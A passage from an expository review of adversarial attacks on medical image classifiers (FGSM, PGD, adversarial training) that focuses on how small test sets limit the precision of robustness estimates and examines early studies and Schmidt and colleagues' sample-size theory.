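# Adversarial robustness of medical image classifiers when training and test images are few

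## How robustness is measured, and how precise a small test set can be

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "normal" for a chest radiograph. Most medical classifiers are now neural networks, functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which developers tune by running the network on images whose labels they already know. Adversarial robustness is the extent to which a classifier still returns the right label after someone has slightly altered the image to make it fail. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists misdiagnosis and insurance fraud among the possible results of such alterations.

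Medical images are seldom plentiful, so researchers train many medical classifiers on a few thousand images and test them on a few hundred. There may not be enough training images to make a network robust, or enough test images to tell whether it is.

Developers usually divide their labelled images into three sets. They train the network on the training set, use the validation set to compare settings, such as how long to train, and keep the test set aside until the end. They need a separate test set because a network with enough parameters can fit its training images and still do badly on new ones, and because the best setting's validation score is partly due to luck. All images from one patient should also go in the same set, since two radiographs of the same child look alike for reasons unrelated to pneumonia. *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray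 Images* (Kermany, 2018), the data page of a widely used paediatric collection, describes its training and test images as coming from independent patients.

### Attacks, and training against them

For each image, the network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The loss function L(θ, x, y) is large when a network with parameters θ gives the correct label y of image x a low score relative to the other labels. Training adjusts θ to lower L, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise L.

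Dong and colleagues define an adversarial example in the usual way, as an image x + δ that the classifier gets wrong although it lies within a distance ε of x. Distance here mostly means the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is called the perturbation budget. Pixels in an 8-bit grey image take values from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every pixel by up to four levels in either direction. The value of ε depends on how pixel values are scaled. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used ε = 0.007 in a well-known demonstration. This value corresponded to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion of pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that same step is about 0.004.

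Goodfellow and colleagues explain why changing pixels by one grey level can matter by starting with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. All the changes push the sum in the same direction, so it moves by ε·m·d, where m is the average size of a weight and d is the number of pixels. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, or one grey level, the sum moves by 0.03 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels and by about 2 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The larger shift may well be enough to change the label. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

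Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is this trick applied to a network:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the direction, moving every pixel by the full ε towards higher loss. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range of 0 to 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. With ε set to a quarter of the pixel range, they raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

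FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for the whole move, and on a curved function that direction may no longer be the right one halfway along. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, the designers of FGSM wanted speed and not the best possible attack, and many small steps do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the small steps:

1. Start from x, or from a random point within the budget around x.
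2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move each pixel by a small step α towards higher loss.
3. Pull back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or out of the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the pulling back and t for the number of the step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

If a pixel starts at level 120 and the attack has a budget ε of four levels and a step size α of one, four upward steps bring the pixel to 124. It then stays there unless the gradient changes sign, which moves it back down. FGSM is the special case of a single step with α = ε.

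In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how well PGD finds the worst image within the budget by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different places but at nearly the same loss, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better, but conceded that PGD might miss isolated worse points. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation, and a weak attack, with too few or badly chosen steps, leaves that limit too high. For this reason, researchers who test defences have adopted AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, as a common standard.

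Both formulas need the gradient, so they require full access to the model, and an attack with such access is called a white-box attack. An attacker without it can compute the altered image on another model, the surrogate, and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Accuracy can differ widely between the two. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against transfer attacks. A robustness figure therefore means little without the attack, the budget and the attacker's level of access.

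A defence is any method meant to keep a classifier correct under attack, or to detect attacked images. The one that recurs most often is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation over a maximisation:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ, with no pixel of δ above ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most for the current parameters. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on those worst cases. E is the average over all images the classifier might meet. Developers don't have all of those images, so they average over the training set instead, which is where having few images affects the calculation. They also can't solve the inner problem exactly, so they run PGD for a few steps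 on every batch of images, which multiplies the computation needed for training.

The earlier version by Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner problem and weighted clean and attacked images equally. It reduced the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, they measured the 17.9% with the same one-step attack they had trained against, so it doesn't show how well the network resists attacks with many steps. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same size, and those networks still got 86% to 90% of the attacked digits wrong.

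### Three ways of counting

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Both are calculated over the whole test set, so an image that the model misclassifies without an attack also counts as a failure in robust accuracy. This agrees with the definition above, because a perturbation of zero is within any budget.

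Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies, but many researchers count only the images that it classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a model classifies 562 of 624 radiographs correctly when they are clean (90.1%) and 462 under attack (74.0%), and the 62 it first misclassified stay misclassified. The attack success rate is 162/624 (26.0%) over all the images and 100/562 (17.8%) over those it first classified correctly. The second rate equals one minus the ratio of robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) to clean accuracy.

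Counting only the images that a model classifies correctly when clean separates the attack's effect from errors the model already made, but it makes models hard to compare. Suppose that, out of 156 test images, model A classifies 148 correctly when clean and 109 under attack, while model B classifies 117 correctly when clean and 94 under attack. The attack success rate is 39/148 (26.4%) for A and 23/117 (19.7%) for B, so B looks more robust, even though A classifies 15 more of the attacked images correctly. The two rates also refer to different sets of images, both smaller than the test set, so each rate is less certain than a reader would expect from 156 images.

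### The precision of a proportion

All of these measures are proportions, and a proportion from a finite test set is an estimate. Each test image contributes a 1 if the model gets it right and a 0 if not, and accuracy is the mean of these ones and zeros. If the model's true accuracy over the whole population of such images is p, a single outcome has variance p(1−p), and the mean of n independent outcomes has standard error

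√( p(1−p) / n )

Since p is unknown, researchers substitute the observed accuracy for it. The standard 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is then the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If researchers drew many test sets from the same population and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true accuracy.

A robust accuracy of 74% on 624 images has a standard error of 1.76 points and a margin of about ±3.4 points, which gives an interval of 70.6% to 77.4%. With the same accuracy on 10,000 images, the margin is about ±0.9 points. A robust accuracy of 65% on 156 images has a margin of about ±7.5 points, and the interval, 57.5% to 72.5%, ranges from a rather poor result to a fairly good one.

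The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of test images, so halving it takes four times as many images. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) simulated test sets of different sizes from the outputs of 19 models on 12 medical classification tasks. They found that a confidence interval 10 points wide (±5) typically takes about 250 images. The formula gives a similar number, 246, for an accuracy of 80%. It gives 385 for an accuracy of 50%, where p(1−p) is largest.

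Attacks lower accuracy from near 100%, where estimates of a proportion are relatively precise, towards 50%, where they are least precise. On the same 624 images, a clean accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of ±1.7 percentage points, while a robust accuracy of 50% has a margin of ±3.9. A test set large enough to measure clean accuracy may therefore be too small to measure robust accuracy.

The standard interval works poorly when measured accuracy is near 0% or 100%, and attacks often push accuracy toward 0%. If an attack leaves none of 156 images correctly classified, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, even though accuracy on other images could be higher. If a model gets 155 of 156 right, the interval runs from 98.1% to 100.6%, which is above the possible maximum. The interval can also be unreliable away from these extremes. *Interval Estimation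 for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports how often the nominal 95% interval contains the true value. With p = 0.5, it does so 95.1% of the time for n = 17 but only 91.9% of the time for n = 40. With p = 0.005, the rate drops from 94.5% at n = 591 to 79.2% at n = 592. The paper concludes that textbook rules for when a sample is large enough do not reliably prevent these problems.

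The Wilson interval repairs most of this. Where the standard interval estimates the standard error from the observed accuracy, Wilson's method asks of every candidate value p whether the observation would be surprising if p were true, with the standard error that p itself implies, and keeps the values that pass. For X correct images out of n, observed accuracy p̂ = X/n and κ = 1.96, the result is

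(X + κ²/2) / (n + κ²) ± ( κ√n / (n + κ²) ) · √( p̂(1−p̂) + κ²/(4n) )

The centre moves a little towards 50%, and the last term keeps the width above zero. The interval now runs from 0% to 2.4% for 0 correct out of 156, and from 96.5% to 99.9% for 155 out of 156. An alternative is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution and contains the true value at least as often as the stated rate. Brown and colleagues call it wastefully conservative because it is wider than necessary, and for samples of 40 or fewer they prefer Wilson's interval or a closely related one.

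In the middle of the range and with a few hundred images the choice hardly matters. For 462 correct out of 624 Wilson's interval is 70.5% to 77.3%, practically the standard one. André and colleagues reach a similar verdict on medical data: Wilson's advantage over resampling methods is of practical size only for test sets of about 25 images or fewer, while the standard interval performs poorly. (Measures such as AUC, which are not simple proportions, need other methods.)

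The interval describes only one trained model, and training the same network again can produce a different one. It is also unsuitable for comparing two models on the same images, because it ignores that both are tested on the same easy and hard cases. Finally, it assumes that the images are independent and come from the population of interest. Several radiographs from one patient are not independent and carry less information than the same number from different patients, so the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

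### How large the test sets are, and why not larger

The paediatric pneumonia set described on Kermany's data page contains 5,856 chest radiographs of children aged one to five from a hospital in Guangzhou. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia* reports a training set of 5,232 images and a test set of 624, of which 390 show pneumonia and 234 are normal. A program that always answered "pneumonia" would score 62.5% on this test set, so a robust accuracy of 65% or 70% is only 2.5 or 7.5 points better. Accuracy on the normal images is measured on just 234 cases, so a result of 74% has a margin of error of ±5.6 points.

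Some publications say BreastMNIST has 78 test images, and others say 156. The correct number is 156, and 78 is the size of the validation set. BreastMNIST belongs to MedMNIST, a family of medical image sets shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels for quick experiments. *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021), the family's own paper, divides 780 breast ultrasound images in the ratio 7:1:2, which gives 546 for training, 78 for validation and 156 for testing. The difference matters because with 78 test images the margin around 65% would be ±10.6 points instead of ±7.5.

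*CheXpert* (2019), from Stanford University, describes a much larger dataset than these, with 224,316 chest radiographs of 65,240 patients. But a program extracted most of the labels from the written radiology reports, and radiologists labelled only 200 studies for validation and 500 for testing. (A study is one examination and may include more than one image.) The 500 test studies were not public at first, so others tested on the validation set instead, as in *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020).

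NIH ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 radiographs, also with labels that software extracted from text, and Yang and colleagues set aside 22,433 of them for testing. Much of the general research on robustness, by comparison, has used CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images, 50,000 of them for training (Fatema, Mohammed and Sehra, 2025, *Taylor-Series Expanded Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Medical Imaging Classification*). That leaves 10,000 for testing.

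| Data set | Images in all | Test set | 95% margin at an accuracy of 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatric pneumonia set (chest X-ray) | 5,856 | 624 images | ±3.4 points |
| BreastMNIST (breast ultrasound) | 780 | 156 images | ±6.9 points |
| CheXpert validation set, used for testing (chest X-ray) | 224,316 | 200 studies | ±6.1 points |
| NIH ChestX-ray14, MedMNIST division (chest X-ray) | 112,120 | 22,433 images | ±0.6 points |
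| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 60,000 | 10,000 images | ±0.9 points |

The margin for ChestX-ray14 is too favourable, since its images come from only 30,805 patients, between three and four images each on average.

At least for CheXpert, the main obstacle to a larger test set was evidently the expert time needed to produce labels good enough to test against, rather than a shortage of radiographs. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021) reports that eight board-certified radiologists each judged 14 findings in all 500 test studies, making 56,000 judgements in total. The majority vote of five of them served as the truth. In the paediatric pneumonia set, two doctors labelled all the images, and a third checked only the test set labels. When expert time is short, developers spend it on the test images and can label only a few. Using labels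 extracted from reports, as in ChestX-ray14, allows much larger test sets, which reduces the sampling error but does not remove the errors in the labels.

Privacy also limits how many medical images are available. Fatema and colleagues list privacy regulations and ethical concerns alongside the time and expense of expert annotation, and Dong and colleagues add the cost of acquiring the images. A hospital must address the patient's rights before releasing a scan, which makes scans harder to publish than ordinary images such as photographs of dogs.

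For rare diseases, money and permission would not be enough to collect a large test set, because too few patients exist. Even a test set that looks large enough overall can give an imprecise detection rate for one disease, since the precision depends on how many images show that disease. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* lists 80 cases in the CheXpert validation set as positive for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung that is not a rare finding. If a model under attack still detected 74% of them, the margin of error would be ±9.6 percentage points.

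## The first attack studies: showing that models fail and ranking them

Researchers first applied these attacks to medical classifiers in 2018. Some tested only whether the attacks would work, while others used them to find the most robust of several networks, which requires far more test images.

### Driving accuracy to zero

For their demonstration in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and Beam (2018) built three classifiers. The first detected diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The second detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in radiographs from ChestX-ray14, and the third detected melanoma in magnified photographs of skin. For each classifier, they took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained to classify everyday photographs from the large ImageNet collection, and trained it further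 on the medical images.

The study attacked each classifier with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02, which is about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the transfer attack, it computed the altered images on a second, separately trained ResNet-50.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under white-box PGD | Accuracy under transfer PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
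| Chest radiograph | 94.9% | 0.00% | 15.1% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0.00% | 37.9% |

Under the white-box attack, the networks' wrong answers had an average confidence of 100%. Finlayson and colleagues argued that medicine is a likely target for such attacks because a diagnosis often determines who gets paid. In one of their scenarios, an insurer requires a classifier to confirm that skin surgery is necessary, and a dermatologist who is paid per operation alters the images to get that result.

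The study gives the sizes of its test sets only as percentages, 12% of the retinal images and 15% of the other two collections. On the study's code page, *adversarial medicine*, the developer puts the share at about 20%, mentions "big problems in these datasets", and trusts them only for proofs of concept. The exact size hardly matters, though, for the claim that the attack works.

A short calculation explains why. Suppose that an attack leaves none of n test images correctly classified. If the true robust accuracy were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives the result a probability of 5% is

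p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: if no image in n survives, the 95% upper bound on robust accuracy is about 3/n. Drug regulators use it in the same way, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, to limit the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has shown. With 30 images the bound is 10%, and with 156 it is 1.9%. (Wilson's interval for 0 out of 156 reaches 2.4% because it reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction, which the rule of three ignores.)

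In *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018) trained two large networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, to separate diseased patients from those with no finding. They used 95,128 radiographs from ChestX-ray14 for training and 200 others for testing, 93 of them with disease. Accuracy on clean images was only 70% to 73%. Five gradient-based white-box attacks, including FGSM and PGD, reduced it to zero in every case but one, where it was 1%. By the rule of three, zero correct out of 200 images means that the true accuracy under attack is below 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

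These zeros were not measured at a fixed perturbation budget ε, however, because Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues let each attack search for the smallest change that would alter the label. They did find the gradient attacks hard to see, whereas anyone looking at the radiograph would notice blurring or reduced contrast.

One of the ten attacks, which changes a single pixel, never worked. A network with a clean accuracy of 70% classifies about 140 of the 200 images correctly, and with no successes on those images, the rule of three puts the attack's success rate below about 2%. Gradient attacks transferred from one network to the other left accuracy between 43% and 59%, compared with 53.5% for always answering "no finding".

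Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, repeated the three tasks of Finlayson and colleagues, again with ResNet-50, on 10,644 retinal, 8,383 chest and 533 skin images. Under PGD with a budget of only 1/255, the models classified 0.00% of the retinal and chest images and 0.43% of the skin images correctly. For the chest images, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.04% on accuracy under this attack. Under FGSM, a one-step attack, accuracy was 1.2% on the retinal images, 1.9% on the chest images and 30% on the skin images, so testing with FGSM alone would have made the skin classifier look far more robust than it was.

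The skin percentages correspond to whole numbers of images only if Ma and colleagues divided by the 467 images that the network had first classified correctly, not by all 533. On that basis, 0.43% is two images and 30% is 140 images, which gives a robust accuracy of 26% over the full test set. Their chest classifier had a clean accuracy of 94% but an AUC (the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one) of only 0.61. Healthy radiographs presumably made up most of the test set, and a network can classify nearly all of those correctly while doing little better than chance at finding the disease.

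### Why medical classifiers are easy to fool

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs. Their comparison is not quite fair. The published attacks on photographs that they cite often needed a budget above 8/255, but those attacks had to produce one particular wrong label, while their own succeeded with any wrong label. Still, Dong and colleagues cite several works in support of the same conclusion.

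Ma and colleagues offered two explanations, the first being the complex texture of medical images. They drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change affects the loss most, and found that the sensitive regions in some medical images were much larger than in photographs and extended well beyond anything a doctor would look at. An attacker therefore has more pixels to exploit. Ma and colleagues admitted that texture is only part of the explanation, since photographs can have complex textures too.

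Ma and colleagues put more of the blame on the size of the networks. ResNet-50 was designed to sort photographs into a thousand classes, and telling a healthy retina from a diseased one may need much simpler patterns. A network with far more parameters than its task requires can fit the training images with a function that changes abruptly close to each of them. To look for such changes, they plotted the loss as they moved away from an image in two directions, one that raised the loss of the network itself and one that raised the loss of separately trained networks. The loss stayed nearly flat around photographs but rose steeply around medical images, where a very small perturbation is therefore enough to change the prediction. However, they plotted only a few example images and never varied the size of the network, so they did not test directly whether size was the cause.

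(They also found attacked images surprisingly easy to detect. A detector that read the network's internal features reached an AUC above 0.98 against every attack. None of the attacks tried to evade the detector, though, and Ma and colleagues expected that better-aimed ones might fool both.)

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, varied the size of the network. They compared five convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the image. Four were ResNets, with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers, and the fifth was CBR-LargeT, a plain CNN with five layers. The images came from the paediatric pneumonia set, a skin collection and a set of optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. For each data set, they made ten random splits into training, validation and test images and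 trained each network ten times. They then attacked about 150 test images per class, or about 300 each for pneumonia and skin and 600 for OCT, which has four classes.

All five networks scored between 95% and 98% on clean images, but their accuracies diverged under white-box PGD. The table gives the mean accuracy over ten runs and its standard deviation, with ε apparently in grey levels.

| Network | Pneumonia, ε = 1 | Skin, ε = 0.1 | OCT, ε = 2 |
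|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 88.4% ± 2.3 | 92.6% ± 1.7 | 78.4% ± 10.7 |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% ± 10.0 | 53.3% ± 10.6 | 55.9% ± 8.6 |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% ± 9.3 | 38.2% ± 7.7 | 35.2% ± 9.3 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% ± 0.6 | 41.8% ± 15.8 | 38.0% ± 8.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% ± 1.2 | 43.6% ± 14.9 | 36.1% ± 11.6 |

Rodriguez and colleagues interpreted this as showing that more complex models are less robust, and advised developers who lack the means to defend a model to choose the smallest one that performs adequately. The gap between 88% and 1% is too large to be sampling error on 300 images. However, the three deepest networks do not follow this pattern. On skin images, ResNet-50 did best of the three, but the differences between them mean little given standard deviations of 8 to 16 points over ten runs. Rodriguez and colleagues also tabulated the budget at which the best and worst networks were furthest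 apart on each data set.

It is also unclear whether size protected CBR-LargeT. Based on its description (32 filters in the first layer, doubling in each later layer, all 7 × 7 pixels), it has about 8.5 million weights, so it is simple because it has few layers, not because it has few parameters. It also lacks the ResNets' skip connections, which carry a signal past several layers.

When Rodriguez and colleagues adversarially trained the four ResNets, the ranking depended on the dataset. Under attack, ResNet-8 did better than ResNet-50 on pneumonia (82% vs. 61%) and skin (82% vs. 75%) but worse on OCT (47% vs. 68%). The OCT dataset was by far the largest of the three, with 84,495 images. Adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, so OCT may have been the only dataset large enough for the deeper ResNet-50.

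### Ranking networks on 650 skin images and five or six brain scans

In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) aimed to rank networks and proposed adversarial examples as a benchmark, because two networks may perform equally well on clean images but very differently on difficult ones. Their skin dataset had 1,300 images of ten kinds of lesion, and they kept half, about 650, for testing. They compared InceptionV3 and InceptionV4, both more than 100 layers deep, with MobileNet, a compact network.

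The three attacks were FGSM; DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the nearest boundary between two labels; and a saliency map attack, which changes only the most influential pixels. Each attack was computed on three separately trained surrogates, one of each design, and each attacked network's accuracy was averaged over the resulting nine transfer attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Fall | FGSM only | DeepFool only | Saliency map only |
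|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 71.0% | 64.1% | 7 points | 52.1% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
| InceptionV4 | 81.0% | 63.3% | 18 points | 43.0% | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| MobileNet | 80.0% | 56.4% | 24 points | 27.4% | 71.0% | 70.9% |

InceptionV3 was the least accurate of the three models on clean images, but its accuracy fell the least under attack, which Paschali and colleagues saw as a contrary trend. InceptionV3 and InceptionV4 were nearly equally accurate under attack, since the gap between 64.1% and 63.3% is about five images out of 650. InceptionV3's accuracy fell less mainly because it started lower, with 29% of the clean images misclassified, against 19% for InceptionV4.

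The fall in accuracy is a poor measure of robustness because a program that always returns the same label loses no accuracy under any attack, and so would rank first. Accuracy under attack is the share of patients who still get the right answer, and the two Inception networks were tied on it.

A gap of five images is also far too small to separate the two networks on a test set of this size. The standard error of a difference between two independent proportions is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here gives a margin of about ±5 points around a gap of less than one point. This calculation is rough because the formula assumes independence and both networks were tested on the same images. By the same formula, shrinking the margin to the size of the gap would take about 25,000 test images.

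The average in *Generalizability vs. Robustness* also obscures differences between the attacks. InceptionV3 leads InceptionV4 by 9 points under FGSM, more than the margin, but trails by 3 or 4 points under the other two attacks. Two of the attacks barely worked on InceptionV3, which scored 72.9% and 73.8% against them, higher than on the clean images, so the averages partly repeat the comparison of clean accuracy. Paschali and colleagues had better evidence for preferring InceptionV4 to MobileNet. Those networks were a point apart on clean images and 7 points apart under attack, a difference of about 45 images, which is somewhat more than sampling error would explain.

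Paschali and colleagues ran a similar comparison on segmentation, in which a network labels every point of a scan rather than the scan as a whole. The usual score is the Dice overlap, which is twice the volume shared by the network's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. They had 27 MRI scans of the brain and kept 20% for testing, which is five or six scans. On clean scans, SegNet scored 0.842, UNet 0.862 and DenseNet 0.861. Under attack, SegNet scored 0.470, UNet 0.453 and DenseNet 0.667. In a later summary, *Adversarial Examples as Benchmark for Medical Imaging Neural Networks*, they wrote of "an astounding 20% difference in robustness" between networks that had performed equally well on clean data, which fits the gap of 0.214 between UNet and DenseNet under attack.

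Each scan contains many labelled points, but points in the same brain are not independent, so the sample size is the number of patients. Even if DenseNet had beaten UNet on all of five scans, the probability that one of two equally good networks would do so by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%. With six scans it would be 3%. A gap of 0.21 may well be real if the scores varied little from scan to scan, but Paschali and colleagues did not report that variation. The difference of 0.017 between SegNet and UNet is too small to rank them on so few patients.

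A few dozen images can be enough to show that an attack works, but ranking networks takes far more because both of the accuracies being compared are uncertain. If two networks score 60% and 65% and their errors are independent, the margin of error on the difference is 5 points with about 700 images and 2 points with about 4,500. A stronger attack does not help, because it reduces every network's accuracy to zero and they can no longer be ranked. Researchers who want to compare networks have to choose a milder attack that leaves the accuracies in the middle of the range, where the estimates are least precise.

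Even with enough test images to compare models precisely, a ranking found on one network may not hold for another. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suspected that their networks would resist attacks better with average pooling, which takes the mean of each small region, than with max pooling, which takes the largest value. Switching to average pooling raised NASNet-Large's accuracy under random noise from 30% to 48%, a gap large enough to detect with 200 images. On the same 200 images, it lowered Inception-ResNet-v2's accuracy from 32% to 14%.

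### What later studies confirmed and revised

Later researchers have readily confirmed that medical classifiers fail under attack, although one chest X-ray evaluation disputes some reports of 100% success for reasons unrelated to the number of test images. They have revised the early results on transfer attacks more substantially. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, pointed out that the earlier medical studies had trained the surrogate and target models on the same data, which a real attacker could do only if the target's developers had used public images. In their experiments on retinal photographs, chest radiographs and slides of lymph node tissue, transfer attacks were much less effective when the two models were trained on different data, and less effective still when their architectures also differed.

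They also found that transfer attacks could be much stronger when both models had first been trained on ImageNet, as the networks of Finlayson and colleagues had. The near-total failure of the retinal classifier under transfer, at 0.01%, thus comes from conditions that suited the attacker, since both models shared an architecture, a source of images and earlier training. Transfer remains a threat. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that attacks on medical models carried over from one CNN to another 72% to 82% of the time. The rate was 91% to 93% between vision transformers, a newer kind of network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another.

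The rankings have held up less well. Paschali and colleagues concluded that depth seems to make classifiers more robust, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that simpler networks are more robust. Outside medicine, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) finds no correlation between the number of parameters and robustness, but finds that vision transformers are generally more robust than CNNs. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) also cites medical studies that favour transformers, but shows that an unnoticeable change to a medical image can make a transformer's internal representation of it match that of a different image. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compared architectures under FGSM and PGD attacks on the MedMNIST collections. Accuracy dropped sharply for all of them, and none was consistently the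 best across data sets.

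## Training on few images: the theory and the medical experiments

For some kinds of data, a training set large enough for high clean accuracy is provably too small for robust accuracy, whatever the training method. Experiments on medical images only partly agree with this theory.

### Two classes in d dimensions

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, replaced real images with a model simple enough for proofs. An image is a list of d numbers, one per pixel, and belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1. The average image of class +1 is θ, and that of the other class is −θ. Each single image is

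x = y·θ + noise

where the noise is independent in every pixel and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A typical pixel of θ has size 1. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), so a single pixel says almost nothing about the class, but all the pixels together still reveal it.

The simplest way to learn from one labelled image is to use it as the weights of a linear classifier, after flipping all its signs if its label is −1. These weights w are θ plus noise, and the classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum of a new image's pixels. For an image of class +1, multiplying the θ in the weights by the θ in the image contributes about 1 per pixel, or d in total. The noise in the weights is independent of the noise in the new image, so their products are equally likely to be positive or negative, and their sum is typically only about σ²√d in size. If σ is half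 of d^(1/4), this noise is about d/4, so the weighted sum is on average about four standard deviations above zero. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is enough for a clean accuracy of at least 99% when σ is small enough.

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues described for linear classifiers, given a budget of ε, lowers this sum by ε times the weights' absolute values added together. Most of that total is noise, which largely cancels out in ordinary use, but the attacker can make all of it count in the same direction.

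For an image of 400 × 400 pixels, d = 160,000 and d^(1/4) = 20. If σ is 10 and the weights come from one example, the sum for a clean image of class +1 averages 160,000 with a standard deviation of about 40,200, so clean accuracy is 99.997%. The weights have an average size of 8.02. An attack with ε = 0.25, a quarter of the typical pixel in θ, therefore lowers the sum by 0.25 × 8.02 × 160,000, or about 320,700. This moves the average to about −160,700, four standard deviations below zero, and robust accuracy is 0.003%.

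More examples help because averaging n of them divides the noise in the weights by √n.

| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.02 | 99.997% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 4.07 | over 99.999% | 45% |
| 5 | 3.66 | over 99.999% | 77% |
| 8 | 2.93 | over 99.999% | 99.8% |

The attack succeeds as long as the average weight is larger than 1/ε, which is 4 here. To bring it below 4, the noise in the averaged weights, σ/√n, has to fall below a fixed level, so n must grow in proportion to σ², which grows as √d. In the example, the attack stops succeeding at about 4 training images. For images of 1,600 × 1,600 pixels, which have sixteen times as many pixels, it stops at about 17, while one training image is still enough for clean accuracy.

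Schmidt and colleagues prove this in general. For budgets up to 1/4, averaging achieves a robust accuracy of 99% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. They also prove that no other method does much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust accuracy of at most about 50%, the same as always giving one answer.

The proof of this lower limit uses the best estimate of θ that can be made from a few noisy examples. This estimate is small in every pixel because the examples provide only weak evidence about each one. If no pixel of the estimate exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from images of class +1 and add it to images of class −1. The two classes then can't be distinguished using what the algorithm has learned from the examples. The attacker needs only one perturbation per class, and the same perturbations work against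 every classifier trained on those examples.

The theorems leave their constants unspecified, so they show how the required number of training images grows but not how many radiographs a hospital needs. If medical images fitted the theorems' data model, going from the 28 × 28 pixels of BreastMNIST to the more usual 224 × 224 would multiply the required number by eight. But neighbouring pixels in a radiograph are strongly correlated, so counting every pixel as a separate dimension probably exaggerates the growth.

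### Data for which the gap disappears

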